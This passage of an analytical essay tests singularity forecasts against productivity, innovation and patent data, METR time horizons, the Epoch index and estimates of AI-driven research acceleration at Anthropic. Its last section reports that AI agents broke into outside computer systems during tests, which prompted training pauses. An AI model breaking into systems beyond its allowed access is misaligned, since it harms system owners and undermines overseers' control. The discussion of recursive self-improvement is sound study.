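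Kurzweil's trillion dollars gives a similar figure. It was nearly 5 per cent of US GDP in 2019, so if all of it appeared over 15 years, growth was about 0.3 points a year higher than reported. His law implies far more unmeasured growth. If a year of progress at the 2000 rate raises output per hour by 2 per cent, the 79 years of progress that the ten-year doubling gives for 2000 to 2026 would have multiplied output per hour by 4.8. The official series, growing at about 2 per cent a year, has risen by a factor of about 1.7. For the higher figure to be correct, official statistics would have to omit nearly two thirds of what Americans now produce in an hour.

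Earlier statistics also missed large benefits from new inventions. Nordhaus cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that the uncounted benefits of nineteenth- and twentieth-century inventions are far larger than those of information technology. Anaesthetics, antibiotics and indoor plumbing were worth much more to people than they paid for them. Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if the missing amount has grown quickly, and a defender of the forecast would have to show that it has.

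### Delays and faster adoption

A second defence is that new technology takes decades to raise productivity. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station. The large gains came only when firms redesigned their factories around the motors. AI may be at a similar stage. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that workers used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of their hours by mid-2025. Doubling what they produced in those hours would have given a one-time rise in total output of less than 6 per cent.

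The delay before new technology affects productivity is a good reason not to judge AI by today's statistics. It is a much weaker defense of a law that has supposedly operated for centuries, because a constant delay moves an exponential curve to a later date without changing its shape. Only a delay that keeps getting longer could cancel the acceleration. Suppose the pace of technological progress doubles every decade and always takes 20 years to show up in productivity growth. Growth in 2026 would then reflect the progress of 2006, and growth in 2016 would reflect that of 1996, so measured growth should still have doubled between 2016 and 2026.

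But Kurzweil argues that delays in adoption are getting shorter. By his count, the telephone took 35 years to reach a quarter of the US population, television 26, the mobile phone 13 and the World Wide Web seven. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) found the same direction of change across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, but adopted newer ones sooner.

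Adoption speed shows the clearest acceleration of the measures in this section, but it has doubled far less often than once a decade. In Kurzweil's figures, adoption time fell to a fifth over the 115 years from the telephone (1876) to the Web (1991), halving about every 50 years. The comparison also favours recent products, because the Web spread over telephone lines and computers that people already had, while the telephone companies had to string their own wires.

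A technology can also reach many people without changing what they do. Comin and Martí Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt a technology, but falling behind in how intensively they use it. Generative AI shows a similar gap within one country. Surveys cited by The Nightly put usage at about 36 per cent at the end of 2025, yet only about 13 per cent of working-age adults use it every day.

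### Huebner's peak in 1873

Productivity statistics measure the economic effects of inventions, so they may miss inventions that have not yet affected productivity. Counting the inventions themselves avoids that delay but again requires choosing which ones to count. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, used a chronology by the science writers Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. He took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages and divided the number in each year by world population.

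The resulting rate rose to a peak in the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. Huebner fitted a bell curve, adjusted for population growth, that peaks in 1873. From the area under the curve, he estimated that humanity had reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. He allowed that the human brain, rather than economics, might set the limit.

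His choice of denominator largely produces the decline. Multiplying the fitted rate by world population gives the yearly number of events that his own curve implies:

| Year | Events per billion people | Events worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 16 | 21 |
| 1900 | 16 | 26 |
| 1950 | 13 | 34 |
| 1980 | 9 | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 36 |
| 2024 | 3 | 23 |

The total rate of innovation nearly doubled in the century after the supposed peak and started to fall only around 1980. Huebner knew that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, but he wanted to measure how inventive the average person was. That is a reasonable question, but the speed of technological change depends on how many inventions people make in total.

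World population also includes many people who had little chance to innovate. In *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the time and place of innovations from Wikipedia articles. They found that innovation was far more concentrated than population. For much of history, a single continent or a few countries produced more than half of it. When population grows fastest in places with few laboratories, innovations per person fall even if every inventor is as productive as before.

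Huebner saw this problem and repeated the test with US patents per US resident. That rate peaked in 1916, had halved by 1985, and was back at 75 per cent of the peak by 1999 (Reason 2005). Huebner treated the recovery as an upswing within a general decline, but it continued. By 2015 the US Patent Office was granting US residents about 141,000 patents for inventions a year, or some 440 per million people, which is above the 1916 peak. The patent series therefore no longer supports a bell curve. The rise does not prove that Americans have become more inventive, however, because changes in patent law and in firms' legal strategies explain part of it.

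Kurzweil told New Scientist in 2005 that Huebner's list was arbitrary and had no basis as a measure of innovation. Kurzweil's own milestone charts are open to the same complaint. John Smart, a futurist who heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argued that innovation is moving out of sight, into software, automated design and supply chains, so people no longer notice the many small advances inside a modern car. Smart may be right, but unless someone finds a way to count the hidden advances, people could use his argument to dismiss any measured decline. The nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler suggested tracking capabilities instead, such as transport speed or the cost of computation, and noted that only some of them had grown exponentially.

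Huebner thought the singularity forecast predicts that innovations per head should rise, because each invention gives later inventors more to build on. Kurzweil's ten-year doubling also implies a rise, since world population has never doubled that fast. Kremer's loop does not, since it could run with no improvement in the average person. A decline in innovations per head would therefore be a serious problem for Kurzweil if the count were reliable.

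### Inventions that nobody has noticed yet

Bunch and Hellemans published their chronology in 2004, with 130 years of hindsight for the 1870s and about ten for the 1990s. If important inventions arrived at a steady rate of 100 a decade, and compilers recognised half of them within 30 years, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on, a list made in 2004 would include 95 from the 1870s, 49 from the 1970s and 19 from the 1990s. The count would fall steeply even though the rate of invention had stayed the same.

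Japanese researchers described an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA in 1987. Few people outside the field had reason to care about it in 2004, but in 2012 other researchers turned the system behind it into the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A chronology written today would probably include the 1987 discovery.

This bias works in the opposite direction from the recency bias that may have shaped the canonical milestones, and a single list can have both. Bunch and Hellemans include 37 events involving space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argues that these entries are padding and that the true decline is therefore steeper than his graph shows. Nobody has measured which bias is larger in this list. Bunch and Hellemans published similar chronologies around 1990, so a researcher could compare how many events from the 1970s each book contains, though the books differ in scope.

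The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports that Woodley (2012) found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's index and one from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. Murray's data stop at 1950, so they cannot confirm a decline in the late twentieth century, the period most affected by the delay in recognition.

The forecast from Huebner's curve is a better test of the curve than its fit to past data. The curve predicts about 23 important developments a year for 2024, roughly as many as in the 1870s, and a rate per person no higher than the highest rate in the Dark Ages. Historians could check this in the late 2030s, when they would have as much hindsight about 2024 as Bunch and Hellemans had about the 1990s.

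### More researchers, less progress from each

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) separated the total from the individual contribution. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* they treat growth as a product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the wages of skilled workers. For the US economy as a whole, that number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5 per cent a year. Productivity growth, which is the product of the two, fell by almost half. To keep growth constant, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years.

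Moore's law is the best-known case studied by Bloom and colleagues. The density of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year for decades, but keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and the records of individual firms.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in chipmaking by dividing the yearly percentage growth in transistors per chip by the number of researchers. Percentage growth is the right measure for testing a forecast of accelerating growth, because under such a forecast the percentage itself will rise. A critic could say that this definition guarantees some of the decline in productivity, since it counts a 35 per cent improvement as the same amount of progress each year, although that improvement added vastly more transistors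 in 2014 than in 1971. Measured by transistors added, each researcher became far more productive.

The forecast does not depend on rising research productivity. Kurzweil expects progress to draw on ever more resources as well as better tools, so a growing workforce could offset harder problems. In Bloom's figures, research productivity falls by 5 per cent a year. For the growth rate to double every decade (7 per cent a year) despite that fall, research effort would have to grow by about 12 per cent a year, doubling every six years. Universities cannot train people at that speed for long, so the historical trend could continue only if machines did much of the research.

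### Disruptive papers and breakthrough patents

To test whether the kind of discoveries being made has changed, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in *Nature*, using an index of disruptiveness that runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores high if later papers cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests that the paper made the earlier work obsolete. If ten later papers cite a study and three of them also cite its references, the score is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4. If ten more papers cite only the references, the score drops to 4/20, or 0.2.

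Between 1945 and 2010, the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by 92 per cent in the social sciences and by 100 per cent in the physical sciences. The average for patents fell by 79 to 92 per cent between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed roughly constant. The averages fell because the number of other papers and patents grew.

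Holst and colleagues (2024) traced the decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper automatically gets the maximum score of 1. Such records are more common for older papers. If 30 per cent of old records lacked references, compared with 2 per cent of new ones, and all other papers averaged 0.05 in both periods, the overall average would fall from 0.34 to 0.07 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues reported that the decline largely disappeared when they removed these records. They also reported that the plotting software had left the highest scores out of the original graphs, which hid the problem.

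Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that the decline remains statistically significant when they apply their critics' exclusions and regression model. They also argued that the critics' database had nearly three times as many papers without references as the original one. The dispute has narrowed to the size of the decline. The published falls of 92 and 100 per cent are not reliable measures of how science has changed.

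Even a perfectly measured decline in average disruptiveness would be weak evidence about the singularity, because no version of the forecast predicts how often later authors cite a paper's references. The number of highly disruptive works, which stayed constant, is more relevant. If the index identifies something like Kurzweil's paradigm shifts, the number of highly disruptive patents should have risen eightfold between 1980 and 2010.

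Bryan Kelly, Dimitris Papanikolaou, Amit Seru and Matt Taddy (2021) compared the wording of US patents since 1840. They looked for patents that differ from those of the previous five years but resemble those of the next ten, and classed the top tenth as breakthroughs. Because the method measures every patent's influence over the same ten years, it avoids the unequal hindsight in Huebner's list, but it cannot yet score recent patents.

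Breakthrough patents per person came in three waves, in the late nineteenth century, the 1920s and 1930s, and the decades after 1980. The last wave contradicts Huebner's steady decline since 1873, but the pattern doesn't fit the continual acceleration that Kurzweil describes either. Kelly and colleagues removed year-to-year differences in the average score to allow for changes in language, so their index would not show it if all patents had become more important together.

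### The complexity brake and Chollet's straight line

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect falling returns. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought it would slow the study of the brain in particular, and therefore the development of the software that a singularity requires, however fast computers became.

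Kurzweil replied that they had underestimated progress in software and overestimated the complexity of the brain. He cited a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He argued that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that much of the brain repeats the same structures.

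The planning problem shows that software can improve faster than hardware, which Allen and Greaves had doubted. But it is one well-defined problem, and it doesn't show how many people worked on those algorithms. The argument from the genome is weaker, because the genome guides the growth of a brain inside a body, and a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because its results include better tools for doing science, yet its progress is roughly linear. By his account, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and medicine has progressed at a steady rate for decades, although the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years. He reasoned that early researchers make the easiest discoveries,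 and that training and communication take more effort as a field grows.

His evidence for linear progress is mostly judgement, and whether progress looks linear depends on the unit of measurement. Life expectancy in rich countries rose roughly in a straight line through the twentieth century, while chip density doubled every two years. His claims about effort agree well with Bloom and colleagues. If output stays constant while the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years, output per researcher halves in the same time.

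Allen, Chollet and Kurzweil can therefore all accept most of the same data. In some fields, both total progress and the effort behind it have grown exponentially. They disagree about whether self-improvement can outpace the growing difficulty of further progress, and the measured difficulty varies widely between fields. Bloom estimates that doubling the density of chips lowers the percentage gain from a given research effort by only about 13 per cent, while doubling the productivity of the whole economy lowers it by almost 90 per cent, the same decline that Roodman used in his model.

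If research effort grew in proportion to the technology it produced, as it might if chips did the research on chips, growth in chip density would accelerate. In the wider economy, research effort that grew in proportion to technology would lead to slowing growth. Roodman's model avoids this slowdown because reinvested capital makes the research budget grow faster than technology.

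## Whether AI progress now shows the predicted acceleration

AI systems now write code and run experiments for their successors, so research effort in AI can grow as the technology improves. If self-improving machines are going to cause a singularity, progress should speed up in AI first. Researchers can look for this speedup without deciding whether recent AI counts as a milestone or waiting for it to raise productivity across the economy.

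### Fast growth, one step and a rising rate

A technology that doubles in ability every four months is improving very fast, but at a constant exponential rate. Hyperbolic growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, so a single drop from eight months to four is not enough to show it.

A single large advance can also look like a faster rate of progress. Suppose the best score on a test rises by 15 points a year, and one year an unusually good model adds 8 points on top of that. That year's gain is 23 points, about one and a half times the usual rate, even though the trend is the same before and after.

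The historical laws predict only a slight acceleration over a few years. If growth follows a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2045, the growth rate should rise by about 17 per cent between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, as the years left fall from 21 to 18. If the rate doubles every ten years, as Kurzweil proposes, it should rise by 23 per cent over the same period. Measures of AI progress are too rough to detect changes that small. A sudden doubling of the rate would be far more than either law predicts.

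### Task horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of 228 tasks, mostly in software. The table gives the doubling times in days for three periods:

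| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Imaginary series with one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 122 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 91 |

The doubling times get shorter down each column, but because the periods overlap, this doesn't by itself show continuous acceleration. The last column shows simple averages for a series that doubles once a year until the end of 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025. That series changes speed only once, yet its averages nearly match METR's figures.

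Comparing individual models does not settle whether progress is accelerating either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months. But METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which corresponds to doubling times from six months down to two and a half.

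The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent and lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent, so progress since 2023 looked about 20 per cent faster than it had with the old set. Of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest.

Later estimates of the doubling time are longer than METR's 89 days. The UK AI Security Institute reported 4.2 months in May 2026, using the stricter threshold of 80 per cent success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four. These estimates do not suggest that the doubling time is still shrinking, although their difference from METR's is within the uncertainty.

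METR's task set is now too easy to measure the latest progress. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) puts the longest time horizon at about 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached that limit that spring.

Even perfectly measured horizons could mislead people looking for a hyperbola. A system that could do everything a person can, however long it took, would have an infinite horizon. The curve would therefore rise to infinity as AI caught up with people on long tasks, even if research had advanced at a steady speed.

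### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in the index, and Clark's *Import AI 458* (2026) counts more than 40. The index can keep rising after models master the easier tests if harder ones replace them.

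Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, 90 per cent faster than before. It has kept roughly that pace, rising about 16 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026.

These figures agree well with the task horizons. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, cites Epoch's rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every four months at 15 points a year, compared with every seven or eight months at the earlier pace of about 8 points. Both measures therefore suggest that progress sped up once, around 2024, and neither shows the rate continuing to rise in the released models.

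### Anthropic's unreleased models

The strongest evidence of a further acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined its internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

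The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and includes models that the company has not released. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, at Mythos, and no change of rate. The published estimates differ according to what they include:

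| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times | Anthropic |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| The same, across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | METR |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | METR |
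| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) | METR |

System cards are the safety reports that companies publish with their models. Haiku's figure is below a sustained doubling, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether Anthropic has reached one.

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 matters because the singularity forecast concerns AI as a field. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores, which would exaggerate the company's acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make the comparison misleading. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals.

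Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers and may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison.

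Two average rates are also too few to identify a curve. A rate 1.9 times as high after October 2025 as before fits a single step in that month and a hyperbola that goes to infinity around October 2027 equally well. The lower end of METR's interval moves that date to the end of 2028, and the upper end moves it to early 2027. The next year of data should help distinguish a step from a hyperbola. After a single step, progress would continue at its present speed, but on the slowest of these hyperbolas it would be about 1.6 times as fast in the coming year as in the last.

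### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on the price of computing, which is easier to compare with his forecast than AI ability is. In 2005 he projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compared this projection with the data in the appendix of Kurzweil's 2024 book, which run from a 1939 German computer to a 2023 Google AI chip. The best machine fell short of the projection by a factor of about a hundred.

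To reach Kurzweil's forecast of 10²⁶ in 2045 from about 10¹⁴ in 2023, computing power per dollar would have to double about forty times in 22 years, or once every six or seven months. Letters from Prometheus projects only 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ by 2045, and 10¹⁹ at most. It does not derive those figures, and the two lower ones imply a doubling time of more than three years, so they may be too pessimistic. Even 10¹⁹ would be one ten-millionth of Kurzweil's forecast.

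Growth in computing capacity accelerated for a time. Letters from Prometheus cites estimates that the world's total computing capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. The doubling time fell from about 16 months to 12. This supports Kurzweil's claim that the growth rate itself was growing, but he was wrong to assume that it would keep growing.

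His other forecasts have a similar record. In 2012, volunteers from the online forum LessWrong judged 42 per cent of his predictions for 2009 to be true. The figure for his 2019 predictions was 24 per cent. Many of the predictions that had failed in 2009 had come true by 2020, so he often predicted the right changes too early.

AI has advanced quickly, even though computing prices have fallen more slowly than forecast, because companies have spent much more on computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010. Progress that depends on rising budgets can slow when investors stop increasing them, even if chips keep getting cheaper.

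### How strong the feedback is

Better AI can speed up AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe the loop in three steps:

1. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so a model needs less computing power to reach a given ability.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models.
3. More capable models add to the research effort, which improves the algorithms further.

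The strength of the loop is the product of the responses at each step. If it is below 1, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one, and progress slows unless people keep adding staff, money or chips. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even when those inputs stay fixed, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

They then estimate each response. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 per cent increase in effort appears to produce a 1 per cent increase in efficiency. Each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

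The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per index point, compounded. It is based on a report by Anthropic's engineers that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, and on the 16 index points the leading models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same 16 points. However, 9 per cent is an average, and each point may now add more to productivity than it did in 2025.

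A feedback loop below the threshold of 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. If its strength is 0.5, a gain of one point leads through better research to another half point, then a quarter, an eighth and so on, for a total of two points. If outside inputs keep growing at their old rate, progress settles at twice its old speed. Such a loop could produce the doubling that METR found at Anthropic without any self-sustaining acceleration. The effect rises steeply near the threshold, with speed multiplied by ten at a strength of 0.9 and without limit at 1.

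The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he measures strength in the same way, its current strength is between 0.1 and 0.2, which would speed up progress by 11 to 25 per cent. Later evidence from METR suggests that his estimate was too low. METR attributes about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. By these figures, AI has multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.6, which implies a strength of about 0.4. The figure of 1.4 for all developers implies a strength of about 0.2, the top of Naam's range.

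Naam's best evidence is about how well AI works without help. OpenAI's models succeeded without intervention on 86 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their time horizon, the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time, was about 15 minutes, and it was about the same in July as the average for the first seven months of the year. METR's benchmark gives horizons of several hours. This difference is good evidence that benchmarks exaggerate how independently AI can work. The July figure is weaker evidence that progress was flat, because researchers tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools improve.

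Most other evidence of feedback comes from the companies themselves and measures activity:

- Anthropic has reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024.
- It has also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and Naam notes that its chart shows no fully autonomous work.
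- A chart by OpenAI, which Willison (2026) describes, shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.
- Anthropic's staff told METR in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

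Code output rose eightfold and reported productivity rose twelvefold, but models improved only about twice as fast. Either people overestimate their productivity gains or something other than writing code, such as the supply of chips for experiments, limits progress, and probably both are true.

Rising costs are a further reason for caution. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in other industries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up from year to year even as each improvement takes more work, so faster progress does not show that research is becoming easier.

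### Disagreement over whether self-improvement has begun

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Much of his apparent disagreement with Naam comes from how the term is defined. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for fully autonomous research or for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. The evidence supports Amodei's claim under the loosest definition, but it does not show autonomous research or settle whether growth is faster than exponential. The two researchers say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

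Self-improvement could also be limited to part of AI development. Suppose that training a model has two stages, each costing one unit, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that stage became free, the gain would only be twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited gain a growth spurt. Over a year or two, it would look like the start of a sustained acceleration.

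The time between generations of models offers another way to test for the predicted acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that AI can reach infinite ability at a finite date only if this time shrinks towards zero. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in 2026, one in July, one in August to September, and one in September to October. These may be parallel projects rather than successive generations, so the dates alone do not show how long a generation takes. But companies could publish the time between generations without revealing how their models work.

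### Feedback that starts late

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a simple example of a self-improvement loop that would not show up in earlier data. In the model, human engineers improve AI at a constant exponential rate until it matches them, and then AI takes over the engineering. If AI starts at a hundredth of human ability and doubles every 18 months, it catches up after about 10 years. Growth then becomes hyperbolic, and the formula gives an infinite value about two years later. A test for a rising growth rate would find no acceleration during the first 10 years.

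The lack of acceleration in AI before 2024 is weak evidence against feedback now. Kendiukhov acknowledges that his sudden switch is unrealistic. He expects AI to help the engineers before it fully replaces them, and he treats a gradual upward bend on a logarithmic chart as a possible early sign. The results at Anthropic could equally be such a bend or a temporary speedup.

The recent data give much less support to Kurzweil's smooth, general law, because AI progress sped up abruptly around 2024 and productivity growth in the wider economy is still slower than it was around 2000. If machines doing research caused the recent acceleration in AI, it supports Good's mechanism instead.

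### How training pauses affect the rate test

Companies deliberately slowed some of their work in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September it paused training of its most capable models. Anthropic suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. Slower measured progress in late 2026 would therefore not show that AI had reached a ceiling or that research had become harder.

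A complete stop of six weeks would cut a year's progress by about 12 per cent. Most of a doubling in annual progress would still be visible, but the 17 per cent rise that a hyperbola ending in 2045 predicts would shrink to about 3 per cent. The real pauses were only partial, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they slowed progress.

Pauses in releases affect public measures of AI progress even when research continues. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so public tests did not include it. If companies later release several delayed models together, the public index will jump and progress will seem to accelerate, although the work was done months earlier. Internal scores dated by the end of each training run would avoid this problem, but only the companies have them.

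Those who expect a singularity should not blame every slow year on pauses. To test that explanation, companies could publish when they stopped training and how much computing power they left unused, and researchers could compare their progress with that of developers that carried on. The comparison would be harder if the whole industry slowed down together, as Amodei proposed in September, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If every leading company agreed to limit its models to the same gain each year, the index would rise in a straight line, as it would if there were no feedback accelerating progress.
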